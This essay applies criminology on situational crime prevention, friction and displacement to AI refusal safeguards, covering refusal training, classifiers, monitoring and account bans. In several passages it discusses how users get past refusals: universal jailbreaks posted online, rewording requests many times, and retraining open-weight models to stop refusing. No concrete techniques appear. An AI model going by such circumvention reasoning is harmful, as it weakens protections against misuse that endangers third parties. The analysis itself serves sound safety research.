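# Situational crime prevention and friction as a model for AI refusal safeguards

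## What is situational crime prevention, and how could it apply to AI refusals?

Situational crime prevention is an approach in criminology that reduces a specific kind of crime by changing the immediate circumstances in which people commit it. Everyday examples include steering locks, airport baggage screening and electronic tags on clothes, none of which makes people more honest. The criminologist Ronald Clarke and his colleagues at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, developed the approach in the 1970s and early 1980s, and police forces, shops and transport companies in many countries have since adopted it.

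AI companies face a similar problem: they train their systems to refuse harmful requests, but some people find ways around the refusals. Whether such a barrier is worth having depends on how people respond to friction, which is anything that makes an act harder but not impossible by requiring more time, skill, money or exposure. Criminologists have studied those responses for about fifty years, mostly among burglars, car thieves and shoplifters.

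### From the offender to the setting

For most of the twentieth century, criminologists explained crime by criminals' upbringing, poverty, personality and friends, so the remedies were treatment, punishment or social reform. Clarke's employer, the Home Office Research Unit, studied treatment through the 1960s and 1970s, with discouraging results. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, recounts a side finding that outlasted the rest. Whether a youth absconded from a training school or probation hostel, or reoffended while living there, seemed to depend more on how staff ran the place than on his personality or background. The researchers reasoned that if staff could design out opportunities for misconduct in an institution, others might do the same for ordinary crime outside.

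Clarke found support in older, scattered research. Cyril Burt had reported in the 1920s that property offences in London rose in winter, with the longer hours of darkness. In experiments Hartshorne and May published in 1928, children's dishonesty varied with how closely adults supervised them. Burglars told interviewers in the 1970s that they picked targets largely to avoid risk and effort. These findings prove little about serious crime, but they did suggest that offending varies with opportunity more than theories of disposition allowed.

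Few criminologists accepted the argument at first. Clarke (1980), in *Situational crime prevention*, summarized the conventional view he opposed, that a physical obstacle only suppresses the impulse to offend, which then emerges on another occasion, perhaps in a worse form. Criminologists call this displacement. People who doubt the value of AI refusals raise a similar objection, that the user will just go elsewhere.

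*Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1983) gave the definition from which later work starts. The approach consists of measures against highly specific forms of crime. These measures manage, design or manipulate the immediate environment, as systematically and permanently as possible, to reduce the opportunities for crime and increase its risks "as perceived by a wide ...". *Refresher*, an online guide for police, reproduces the full definition.

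Clarke illustrates how narrow "highly specific" is with a study of domestic burglary by Poyner and Webb. In the British city they studied, burglars who wanted cash and jewellery apparently worked on foot, in older houses near the centre. Burglars who wanted televisions and video recorders drove to newer suburbs and needed somewhere inconspicuous to park. Poyner and Webb proposed better security and surveillance at the burglar's point of entry for the inner city, and better sightlines over roads and parking places for the suburbs. A single policy against "burglary" would have addressed only one of these patterns. "AI misuse" is just as loose a category, since a fraudster who wants a thousand scam letters has little in common with a person who wants help with a pathogen.

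The closing words of the definition matter too. An obstacle can deter someone only if he notices it, so its effect depends on the offender's estimate of effort and risk, which may be wrong. Clarke also thought that everyone has some probability of offending, depending on their situation, and he drew no sharp line between criminals and other people.

The 1983 definition covers opportunity and risk. Clarke and his collaborator Derek Cornish later widened the scheme, partly in response to the psychologist Richard Wortley, who argued that settings can provoke crime as well as permit it. The current version, set out in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (Cornish and Clarke, 2003), groups twenty-five techniques under five strategies: increase the effort of a crime, increase its risks, reduce its rewards, reduce provocations and remove excuses. AI refusals mainly increase effort,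 while monitoring and account bans increase risk.

Clarke expected political opposition from the start, and in 1983 he noted that some people associated the approach with a "fortress society". In 1997 he listed complaints from several sides. Liberals said that it tinkered with symptoms, and conservatives said that it punished law-abiding people by reducing their freedom and privacy. The conservative complaint also applies to AI, because a refusal rule affects every user who asks, and most of them mean no harm.

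### What offenders weigh

In the mid-1980s, Clarke and Cornish developed the rational choice perspective to explain why a modest obstacle would change an offender's mind. The economist Gary Becker had earlier modelled crime in terms of costs and benefits, but Clarke thought that economic theory assumed a degree of careful calculation that didn't fit people whose crimes are often opportunistic and reckless. In his and Cornish's version, offenders want ordinary things such as money, status, sex and excitement, and they make quick, sometimes crude decisions about how to get them, with little information.

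*Situational measures and mechanisms*, a textbook chapter, calls this a very weak version of rational choice. This version requires only that offenders take some account of effort, risk and reward, and that they could have done otherwise. It makes no assumptions about what they want or how badly they want it.

Cornish and Clarke also distinguished between becoming willing to commit some type of crime, which happens over weeks or years, and deciding on a given occasion whether to commit a particular crime. Situational measures target the second decision. An AI refusal is similar because it comes after someone has already decided to ask, and it does not address their reasons for asking.

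The textbook chapter gives an example of a small obstacle: clothes shops may hang garments with the hangers facing in alternate directions, so that a thief cannot lift an armful off the rail at once. The thief can still steal, but has to take less or spend longer doing it. Few situational measures make a crime impossible, but they succeed if enough people decide that the crime is no longer worth committing.

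Suppose a person acts when the benefit they expect, *b*, exceeds the effort and risk they expect, *c*. A measure that adds friction *f* raises *c* to *c + f*. It stops only the people for whom *c < b < c + f*, because those with a lower *b* would not have acted anyway and those with a higher *b* still will. How much harm it prevents depends on how many people fall in that range and what they would have done. Neither can be derived from theory, so both have to be estimated from evidence for each type of crime.

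### Offender, target and guardian

In the United States, Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson explained crime through the habits of its victims. Their 1979 routine activity theory holds that a direct predatory crime needs three things to coincide in time and space: a motivated offender (they wrote "likely"), a suitable target, and the absence of a capable guardian. The guardian can be a police officer but is more often a neighbour, a shop assistant or someone who happens to be at home.

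Cohen and Felson took the supply of offenders for granted and looked at the other two elements. They attributed much of the rise in American burglary between 1960 and 1970 to changes in daily life. More homes stood empty during the day because more women went out to work and more people lived alone. Televisions had also become light enough to carry off.

An AI system misused against a third party is neither the offender nor the target in this scheme. It fits better under a further element that Clarke proposed, "crime facilitators", by which he meant the essential tools of particular crimes, such as cars, credit cards and weapons. An AI system that helps a person write malicious software is a facilitator in this sense, and the company that runs it is well placed to act as guardian, since it can monitor the tool's use and withdraw it. Clarke's closest precedent is the telephone. Obscene calls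 seem to have fallen substantially after Caller-ID came to New Jersey, and he attributed the fall to the threat to callers' anonymity.

### How companies protect an AI service

Developers usually start with refusal training. A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, some of it dangerous, and the developer then trains it further on examples of declining harmful requests. This makes the model strongly inclined to refuse such requests but does not guarantee refusal. Much of the dangerous knowledge stays in the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), so an unusually worded request may still bring it out.

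Classifiers are programs, separate from the model, that score requests and answers. An input classifier scores each request before the model answers it, and an output classifier scores the answer, often while the model is still producing it. The service blocks anything that scores above a threshold the company chooses. A stricter threshold catches more misuse but also turns away more legitimate users, such as biology students. Refusal training and classifiers make up most "refusal safeguards", the measures that stop an AI system from giving harmful help.

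Companies also monitor use and can ban accounts when they find misuse. Monitoring can detect patterns that no single message reveals, such as a user rewording the same forbidden question forty times. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists hardware, prompts, internal computations and outputs as places to monitor, and it warns that the methods have substantial limitations. A banned user may open another account, so bans are more effective where the company attaches a name to each request by checking identity, for instance through a phone number, a payment card or an official document.

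No single layer is reliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from doing even well-known and overtly harmful things. Evidence on how well safeguards work in real use is limited, and companies differ widely in how much they disclose. Using several layers can help because one can catch what another lets through. If two layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and missed independently, one in a hundred would get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, because a trick that gets past one layer may well get past the next.

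A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, so its user doesn't have to find a new one for each question. An open-weight model is a model whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer is no longer what Cohen and Felson call a guardian, because it cannot monitor use, screen requests or ban users, and a person with some technical skill can train the model to stop refusing.

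### The analogy and its weak point

The analogy's central claim is that a refusal people can get past may still prevent harm if getting past it takes more effort than some of them will make. In the notation above, *f* is the effort needed to get past the refusal, and the safeguard does some good if some would-be wrongdoers' limit on effort falls between *c* and *c + f*. The offenders here are human users. Some 2026 papers, including *Deviant Machines* and Ozer and Nti's *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, apply the same criminology to AI agents as offenders, which is a different question.

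*f* is easy to overestimate. A user does not need to get past the refusal if he can get nearly the same help from an open-weight model, a rival service or a library. The relevant friction is therefore the effort his easiest alternative takes, plus whatever he loses by settling for worse help. Also, while each burglar has to force his own door, a jailbreak that one skilled person posts online may work for everyone who reads it until the company fixes the flaw. On the other hand, attempts on a monitored service can leave a record, so getting past a refusal may carry a risk of exposure as well as take time.

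A larger difficulty is that the evidence for situational prevention comes mostly from common, opportunistic crime, while the gravest AI misuse would come from very few, very determined people. An opportunistic offender offends when it is easy and otherwise gives up or does something else. Cornish and Clarke trace the early techniques to work on car theft, burglary, robbery and vandalism, which are frequent enough for researchers to count before and after a change. Although they assumed a practised predator with few scruples, they aimed to reduce offending by "professionals" and did not expect to prevent it.

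Reducing the number of attempts is a good result for burglary, but it is much less reassuring for mass-casualty aspirants, people or groups who want to kill many people and will spend months or years trying. A single success among the remaining attempts could outweigh all the attempts that friction stopped. Their *b* is so large that an extra afternoon, or even an extra month, will hardly affect their willingness. If friction stops them, it will probably be because it requires skill they lack or delays them until somebody notices. The simple comparison of *b* with *c + f* doesn't account for either of these effects.

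Clarke held that situational prevention applies to every kind of crime, including deeply motivated ones, because all offenders take some account of risk and difficulty. His most striking example, published in 1997, was baggage screening, which he credited with virtually eliminating aircraft hijacking. The attacks of September 2001 came four years later. His other examples of success against "hardened" offenders involved robbers of post offices, shops and banks, who wanted money and could look for it elsewhere. These examples are thin support for a claim about people who want mass death. His advice on method is sounder. He recommended establishing the limits of situational prevention by studying closely how people commit a particular offence, rather than deducing them from assumptions about motive.

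## Does making a crime harder to commit reduce it?

Some of the best evidence comes from changes that were not intended to prevent crime. After a country switched to a cheaper fuel, or began fining motorcyclists who rode without helmets, researchers noticed that a harmful act had become harder to carry out and much less common. The timing of such changes has little to do with how many people want to commit the act, so they work somewhat like experiments. But the changes were not randomly assigned, so researchers have to rule out other reasons for the fall.

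### Suicide and the gas supply

The example criminologists cite most often is suicide in England and Wales. In the 1950s British homes burned coal gas, which contained a lot of carbon monoxide, and about half the people who killed themselves used it. During the 1960s gas makers began to use oil instead of coal, which made the gas less toxic. After 1968 natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide, gradually replaced it. The purpose of these changes was cheaper fuel, and their effect on suicide was unintended.

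In *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, Clarke and Mayhew (1988) attributed a large fall in suicides to this change. The table below shows the figures for five of the years reported in *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998). The last column is the difference between the two before it.

| Year | All suicides | By domestic gas | By other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
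| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1968 | 4,584 | 988 | 3,596 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

Suicides fell by 35% between 1963 and 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. If everyone had switched to another method, the total would have stayed about the same.

Estimates of how many people switched to other methods depend on the years compared. Between 1963 and 1975, gas suicides fell by 2,345 and suicides by other methods rose by 324, about one for every seven fewer gas suicides. Lester, in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, a review of research on restricting lethal means, uses the longer span from 1958 to 1977. Over those years, suicides by other methods rose by 1,275, almost half of the fall in gas suicides. But more than half of that rise had happened by 1963, before most of the detoxification, so the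 loss of toxic gas can hardly explain that part.

Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that gas suicides fell in every age group and in both sexes as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell, as one would expect if the gas was the cause. He also found that other methods generally became more common, markedly in some groups. Unemployment may explain part of this increase. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, report a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicide by other methods from 1955 to 1980. Two series that rise over the same decades often correlate even if they are unconnected, but the correlation was still 0.70 for the shorter period from 1964 to 1974.

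Total suicides did not fall in Scotland or the Netherlands, however, when their gas became safe. In *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew argued that suicide by other methods was rising there for unrelated reasons, and that this hid the benefit. Lester and his colleagues tested this with regression analysis. They found signs in the Netherlands that people had switched methods, but none in Scotland. The English result is still strong evidence that many people do not look for a substitute, though the proportion seems to vary from place to place.

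Clarke and Mayhew reasoned that if removing one convenient method prevents an act as deeply motivated as suicide, removing opportunities should also prevent crimes, since most crimes have weaker motives. Their argument depends on deep motives also being lasting. A suicidal crisis can be intense and still pass, and a person who survives it may not try again. A terrorist's motive may be no more intense but last for years, so the gas figures are weak evidence that removing one method would stop him.

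### Car exhaust and handguns

A later change in the United States made suicide by car exhaust slower but still possible. Emission rules that began in 1968 cut the carbon monoxide in new cars' exhaust from 8.5% to 0.05% by 1980. Fatal poisoning took much longer as a result, which gave other people time to intervene and the suicidal person time to reconsider. According to Lester, suicides by this method levelled off in America after 1968 and perhaps declined slightly. In England and Wales, which had no such rules, they rose sharply after 1970.

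The comparison with a second country is an advantage over the gas study, although some of the British increase may have come from people who would earlier have used gas. The American effect was also slow to appear, partly because older cars stayed on the road. The rate dropped at once among men, but rose for another eight years among women before falling. Most of these studies did not check whether people had turned to other methods.

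Lester also reviewed research on guns, which bears more directly on violence against others. American states with stricter handgun laws had fewer firearm suicides, and the rate of suicide by all other methods was not significantly related to the laws. Restrictions on buying and selling mattered most. The laws were not significantly correlated with firearm homicide, but some of his other comparisons, which estimated gun ownership indirectly, did link ownership to firearm homicide. He concluded that restricting access to lethal means seems to prevent both suicide and homicide, but that the evidence is clearer for suicide. These findings are all correlations between places that differ in many other ways.

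### Motorcycles and helmets

West Germany required riders of powerful motorcycles to wear helmets from January 1976 and extended the rule to smaller ones in July 1978, but there was no penalty for breaking it until on-the-spot fines were introduced in August 1980. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) examined police records of thefts from 1972 to 1986. The law had no effect on theft while it was unenforced. Once the fines began, a thief riding without a helmet was likely to attract attention, and recorded thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986.

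Anyone who planned a theft could easily overcome the obstacle by bringing a helmet. Mayhew and colleagues distinguished four reasons for stealing a motorcycle: to sell it, to keep it, to ride it for fun and to get home. They expected the fines to affect mainly the last two kinds of theft, which are often impulsive. From the size of the fall in thefts, they inferred that perhaps most had been of these kinds. This inference is plausible, but they had no direct information about thieves' motives to confirm it.

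They also checked whether thieves had switched to cars or bicycles. Between 1980 and 1986, motorcycle thefts fell by almost 99,000, while car thefts rose by only about 6,000 and bicycle thefts fell. Some early switching to cars is possible, because car thefts rose by about 18,000 between 1980 and 1983, roughly half as much as motorcycle thefts fell. But from 1983 to 1986 motorcycle thefts fell by another 64,000, and car thefts also fell, by 12,000. Bicycle thefts rose by 95,000 in the first two years, but motorcycle thefts fell by only 18,000 in that time, so most of the rise must have had another cause.

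The study had no comparison group of motorcycles outside the law, so Mayhew and colleagues argued against the main rival explanations. A shrinking population of teenage boys should have reduced other thefts as well, but those rose by 21%. Motorcycle registrations did not increase after 1980, so the market had not become saturated. Helmet laws also had similar effects elsewhere, which supports their case. In London, motorcycle thefts fell by 24% in the first year, from 5,280 to 3,997. In the Netherlands, the share of national survey respondents who reported being victims of motorcycle theft fell from 10.0% to 6.4%. *Role of Helmet Laws in Preventing Motorcycle Theft in Madras, India* (Natarajan and Clarke, 1994) reports a reduction there too.

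A usage policy that an AI company publishes but doesn't enforce resembles the West German law before 1980.

### Engine immobilisers

Clarke worked on both the gas and the motorcycle studies, and he was arguing for his own approach. Two economists at Tilburg University later did a more rigorous study of engine immobilisers, which prevent hot-wiring by blocking a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition. The European Union required immobilisers in every new car sold from October 1998, and manufacturers fitted them to different models at different times between 1995 and 1998.

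In *The Engine Immobilizer* (2013), van Ours and Vollaard used these differences to separate the effect of the device from other trends. They had records of every car stolen in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008 and studied twenty-four models. Their main equation was, in simplified form,

ln(theft rate) = β × (share of cars with the device) + year + age + model + year of manufacture.

The last four terms control for differences in how common theft was across calendar years, car ages, models, and years of manufacture. β measures the remaining difference when a particular model gets the device.

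They estimated β at −0.72 and described this as a 72% reduction in the risk of theft. But the equation is in logarithms, so −0.72 means a fall of about 51%. The raw averages are consistent with the lower figure, since each year thieves took 3.89 per thousand cars without the device and 1.87 with it.

Some theft shifted to older cars. Their theft rate rose by roughly a quarter or a little more after protected versions of the same model came on the market, though the estimate is imprecise. The journal version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), estimates that the device reduced car theft by 40% after allowing for this shift. It calculates that fitting 34 cars with the device, at 50 euros each, averted one theft. That comes to 1,700 euros per theft averted, well below the lowest estimate the economists quote for the cost of a stolen car to society, about 5,000 euros.

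The effect varied widely between kinds of car. Converted from logarithms, the estimates show that the device cut thefts of the cheapest models by about half. For executive cars the estimate was only about 15%, and it was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Executive cars had been about four times as likely to be stolen as the smallest city cars, so the estimated effect was smallest for the owners at greatest risk. The economists suggest, based partly on anecdotes from police investigators, that joyriders and people stranded after a night out take cheap cars from the street and give up easily, while professional thieves want expensive cars and are willing to steal the keys or tow the car away.

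Other research supports a sizeable effect but gives immobilisers a smaller role in the overall decline of car theft. *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a British government report, credits them with 25 to 50% of the drop in stolen vehicles up to 2013.

### Why a small obstacle can have a large effect

One reason obstacles reduce crime is that many intentions are brief. Someone who wants to steal a motorcycle to ride home at two in the morning has no use for it the next day, so an obstacle that delays him by an hour in effect prevents the theft. The same applies to a person in a brief suicidal crisis. In such cases, even a strong motive can be thwarted by an obstacle that delays the person until the intention passes.

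People also search less for alternatives than a critic might expect. Felson and Clarke describe a shopper who sometimes steals from his usual supermarket until it improves its security. He is unlikely to change supermarkets to steal unless the other shop is equally convenient, and even less likely to start robbing pensioners of their groceries, because his thefts were a by-product of shopping there. Even people who live by crime can manage with less of it. Felson and Clarke see no reason to think that a bank robber needs a fixed income, and they expect him to commit fewer robberies if robbery becomes harder, just as other people put up with a lower income.

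The remaining reason is that a crime may need several things to go right. *Situational measures and mechanisms* reproduces an example from Cornish, who broke joyriding into nine steps and listed how each could fail. The thief might forget his tool, the car park might be closed, the owner might come back, or the gates might have shut for the night by the time the car is running. Suppose a crime has five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and failure at any one ends the attempt. The chance of completing the crime is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An obstacle that halves the chance of success at one step also halves the chance of completing the crime, to about 30%.

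This arithmetic assumes that an offender who fails does not try again. If he can repeat the difficult step without penalty, the obstacle becomes much less effective. A person with a one-in-ten chance per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts, and halving his chance per attempt lowers that only to 64%. A car thief who breaks a window and fails has to leave before somebody comes, but a person rewording a question to a chatbot can try again within seconds, unless the company limits him.

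### When offenders adapt

Manufacturers fitted steering locks to all new cars in England from January 1971. *Situational measures and mechanisms* reproduces London figures in which thefts of new cars fell from 192 in 1969 to 47 in 1973, while thefts of older cars rose from 725 to 871. The total barely changed, going from 917 to 918. The locks protected the cars that had them, but cars without them were still plentiful. On these numbers, the locks prevented no thefts overall, though comparing two years cannot show whether theft would have risen without them.

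Thieves eventually learned to defeat the immobiliser itself. For about ten years they could do little without the key, according to van Ours and Vollaard. Then some worked out how to start a car without one by reprogramming its electronics. Because the rule had put the same kind of device in every new car, a method that defeated it could be used on a very large number of cars. The economists acknowledge that uniform protection gives thieves a reason to concentrate their efforts in this way. Even so, the new method required preparation and technical knowledge that most occasional thieves lacked, and the device's measured benefit hardly declined over the ten years of new cars they studied.

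The need for skill also limited adaptation on the London Underground, where ticket machines accepted fake coins. Any schoolboy could make a false 50p piece by wrapping a smaller coin in foil, and at the peak the machines took almost 95,000 of these a month. When engineers changed the machines to reject them, false £1 coins appeared, but these took metalworking skill and equipment to make, and fewer than 3,500 a month turned up. Officials thought they had only moved the problem, but Felson and Clarke doubt that the same people were responsible, because many of the £1 coins were in stations that had not had the earlier problem.

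Ekblom and Hirschfield (2014), in *Developing an alternative formulation of SCP principles*, raise a problem with treating effort, risk and reward separately, which is that an offender can trade one against another. If a measure makes a crime take more effort, and the reward is large enough, he may accept more risk to avoid that effort. The measure would then have changed how he offends without making him less likely to offend.

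Ekblom and Hirschfield helped build a guide for British security managers, who needed to stop people from scouting stations, stadiums and similar sites before an attack. They started with Clarke and Cornish's twenty-five techniques and decided that several did not suit highly motivated perpetrators. For instance, making it easier to comply with the rules will reduce littering but will do little to stop someone planning a bombing. Their own list focuses on what the perpetrator is trying to achieve at each stage and how to frustrate it. The list offers a way to think about prevention but no evidence that the measures work.

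For AI, the trade-off between effort and risk can work in the defender's favour. If a safeguard makes it tedious to get help in small, innocent-looking pieces, an impatient user may ask outright instead, which saves him effort but exposes his intent. This helps the defender only if someone is monitoring the requests.

### Angry and impulsive offenders

Criminologists who study emotion and culture have raised a different objection to situational prevention. Keith Hayward argued in 2007 that the rational choice model behind situational prevention fits people who steal for gain much better than people who offend out of anger, excitement or bravado. He thought that consumer culture encourages impulsiveness and a desire for immediate gratification, and that weighing risks and rewards misses what such offences mean to the people who commit them. Graham Farrell replied in 2010 that the model already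 counts thrills and status among an offender's rewards. He added that situational measures had worked against expressive crimes as well as crimes committed for gain.

Felson and Clarke had made a similar case in 1998. They pointed out that fights are more common in large, crowded pubs with inexperienced staff and many drunken young men who don't know one another. A brawl may begin because a man returns from the toilet to find his chair taken and feels that he has lost face in front of others. On this account, the audience, the drink and the jostling contribute to the fight along with the man's anger, and a landlord can do something to reduce them. The evidence is weaker than for car theft, because men who like fighting may choose that sort of pub.

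Farrell's argument about impulsive crime seems stronger than Hayward's. Joyriding is among the most expressive property offences, since the thief takes the car for excitement and does not keep it. Yet the motorcycle and immobiliser studies both suggest that friction worked best on joyriders and others acting on impulse, and least well on professionals who planned. If so, added effort works better on emotional offenders than on calculating ones, the opposite of what Hayward's contrast between them implies, although he may be right that the model gives a thin account of why people offend.

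How long the motive lasts and whether the offender plans matter more. A furious man who has to spend a day finding a weapon may have calmed down by evening. A person who has held a grievance for two years combines strong emotion with patient preparation, and none of these studies measured how friction affects such people.

### Conditions to check against AI misuse

Mayhew and colleagues concluded that offenders are most likely to switch to another offence when it serves a similar purpose without much more risk or effort. The other studies suggest further conditions under which friction works well. Each has a counterpart in AI that a company or an outside researcher could in principle measure.

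| Friction works best when | What to measure for AI misuse |
|---|---|
| The wish to act fades during the delay | How many refused users try again, and how much later |
| Substitutes are harder to get or serve the purpose less well | How much help a user gets from open-weight models, rival services and published sources, and with what effort |
| The barrier covers most of the available means | What share of equally capable AI systems have comparable safeguards |
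| Getting past it takes skill that most offenders lack | How long a novice needs, including with jailbreaks that other people have posted |
| Failure costs the offender something | How many attempts a user can make before the company limits or bans him |
| Defenders repair the barrier faster than offenders learn to beat it | How long a jailbreak keeps working after its discovery |

These conditions can hold for one kind of misuse and not for another. A teenager who asks for a cruel fake image of a classmate may meet the first condition but not the second, because another website will make the image for him. Someone who wants to cause mass casualties fails the first almost by definition, so the effect of a refusal would depend on their skill and the consequences of failed attempts. The nearest comparison in these studies is professional thieves who target executive cars, and immobilisers had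 little measurable effect on them.

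## Do blocked offenders move to other targets and methods?

When manufacturers fitted steering locks to new cars in England, thieves in London took more of the older ones. Critics of situational prevention expect similar displacement almost everywhere. Geoffrey Barnes identifies two beliefs in their objection, that displacement is inevitable and that it is always bad because it leaves no overall fall in crime. Clarke opposed the first belief, which is the conventional view. Criminologists call it hydraulic because it likens the urge to offend to water under pressure.

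When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 study, only 43% said they would look for another opportunity after something stopped them. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. The criminologist Nick Tilley argues against the hydraulic view that blocked crime always moves elsewhere by asking whether crime would rise if everyone removed their locks, alarms and other security. Nearly anyone would say yes, and if that is right, existing security must prevent some crime that does not turn up elsewhere. This is a good argument against total displacement, but it does not show how much crime moves when someone adds one more obstacle.

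### Six kinds of displacement

Criminologists distinguish six kinds of displacement. In spatial displacement, an offender moves to another place, as when a drug dealer leaves a heavily policed corner for the next street. In temporal displacement, he offends in the same place at a different time. Target displacement means choosing a different victim or object, such as an older car without a steering lock. Tactical displacement means committing the same crime by another method, as when more burglars came in at the front after one scheme closed off the backs of houses. Offence displacement is a change to another type of crime, such as from burglary to shoplifting. In perpetrator displacement, someone else takes the opportunity the first offender left, as when a newcomer serves an arrested dealer's customers.

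Switching to another AI model after a refusal is closer to tactical or target displacement than to spatial displacement, because the person changes tools but not location.

A measure can also reduce crime beyond the places or targets it protects, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. A burglary prevention scheme in Liverpool, for instance, seems to have benefited nearby houses that received no new security. Clarke and the criminologist David Weisburd proposed two explanations in 1994. Offenders may not know how far a measure extends and may overestimate their risk outside it, which is deterrence. Or they may decide that the remaining targets are too much trouble for the reward, which is discouragement.

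### What 102 evaluations found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, looked for displacement and diffusion in 102 evaluations of situational measures. One evaluation could include several checks, such as one for thefts moving to nearby streets and another for thieves moving to other goods. The abstract of the 2017 reprint gives a total of 574 checks, but the published table adds up to 572. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a police guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks the results down by type. The last row of the table below is the total minus the spatial checks.

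| Type | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | 31 | 11 (35%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |
| All except spatial | 300 | 84 (28%) | 52 (17%) |

Displacement and diffusion are almost equally common only when the spatial checks are included, and these make up almost half of the total. Without them, 28% of checks found displacement and 17% found diffusion. Most checks of every type found no displacement, which counts against the hydraulic view with or without the spatial checks. But using the review to suggest that protecting one AI model will reduce misuse of its rivals means relying mainly on results about neighbouring streets.

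These percentages measure the share of evaluations with evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, not how much crime moved. Two reviewers separately checked each evaluation for such evidence, according to *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, a note from the same centre. A slight rise in nearby thefts could count as displacement, as a large one did. Many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer, and a few reported an effect without giving any data. The centre therefore recommends using the figures only as a general guide.

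Two reviews from the 1990s show how much the method of counting matters. John Eck found little or no displacement in 91% of 33 studies and a substantial amount in the other three. Hesseling found none in 40% of 55 studies, which implies that most reported at least some. That share is much higher than Guerette and Bowers's 26%, but he counted whole studies while they counted each check for displacement, and a study that makes several checks has more chances to find some.

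### How much of the gain moves away

To judge whether a measure was worthwhile, researchers need to compare the crime it displaced with the crime it prevented. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient for this purpose. It uses crime counts from a protected area (*R*), a surrounding buffer area where displaced crime would probably go (*D*), and a control area that shows the general trend (*C*). With 1 for the period before the measure and 2 for the period after it, the formula is

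WDQ = (D₂/C₂ − D₁/C₁) ÷ (R₂/C₂ − R₁/C₁).

Suppose burglaries in the protected area fall from 100 to 60, those in the buffer area rise from 100 to 110, and those in the control area stay at 1,000. The quotient's numerator is 0.11 − 0.10 = 0.01 and its denominator is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, so the quotient is −0.25, which means that displacement to the buffer area offset a quarter of the reduction. *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, also gives a formula for the total net effect. When the control area is steady, this is the drop of 40 burglaries in the protected area minus the rise of 10 in the buffer area, or 30 prevented overall.

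A quotient between 0 and −1 means that displacement cancelled part of the gain, and a quotient below −1 means that displacement exceeded the gain. A positive quotient indicates diffusion. If burglaries in the buffer area had fallen to 90, the quotient would have been +0.25 and the measure would have prevented 50 burglaries in total. Bowers and Johnson attribute displacement to a measure only if crime fell in the protected area, because otherwise the measure pushed no crime out.

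The quotient comes with no margin of error, and small counts fluctuate. A count of about 100 burglaries can easily vary by ten between periods by chance, so the extra ten in this example may not reflect a real change. The result also depends on where researchers draw the buffer, because a narrow one will miss offenders who moved farther away.

Guerette and Bowers could make this comparison in only 13 of the 102 evaluations. When crime did move in these cases, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved, so on average the measure still reduced crime overall. All of these comparisons concerned spatial displacement, and the review gives no net figure for offenders who changed their methods or targets.

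Later reviews agree with this result. In 2012 Johnson and colleagues updated the review of situational measures and found diffusion just as likely as spatial displacement. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, looked at police operations in particular places and concluded that diffusion was the more likely outcome. 3ie, an organisation that appraises research reviews, rates confidence in the journal version as "Low" in its evidence map. The reviews also include some of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

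### Following offenders in Jersey City

Most evaluators have treated displacement as a side issue. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2006) studied it directly in Jersey City, New Jersey. In the 1990s, police there concentrated on two small areas, one known for prostitution and the other for drugs and violence. In the prostitution area, they assigned two full-time officers, ran seven undercover operations against customers, and had a troublesome patch of woodland fenced off. The drug area, which previously had two officers, got a nine-officer task force, and prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders. The researchers had officers avoid giving extra attention to the surrounding blocks, where displaced crime should have been easiest to see.

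For *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010), twelve trained observers made more than 6,000 twenty-minute observations of single blocks before, during and after the police operations. The study reports that visible prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70% in the first month and visible drug activity by 55%. Neither moved into the surrounding blocks. Prostitution there also fell, by 38 to 64% after adjustment for citywide trends. Drug activity in the blocks around the drug site seemed to fall too, but the adjusted change was not statistically significant.

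The researchers interviewed 98 people the police had arrested, and only three prostitutes and six people from the drug site said they had moved. Prostitutes preferred streets where they knew they could get help. Drug dealers expected violence if they set up on someone else's ground, and one said, "That's how people get themselves killed." Offenders also didn't know where the operation ended, which may have kept them away from neighbouring blocks. Some of the fall in those blocks probably happened because the people who used to offend there were in jail.

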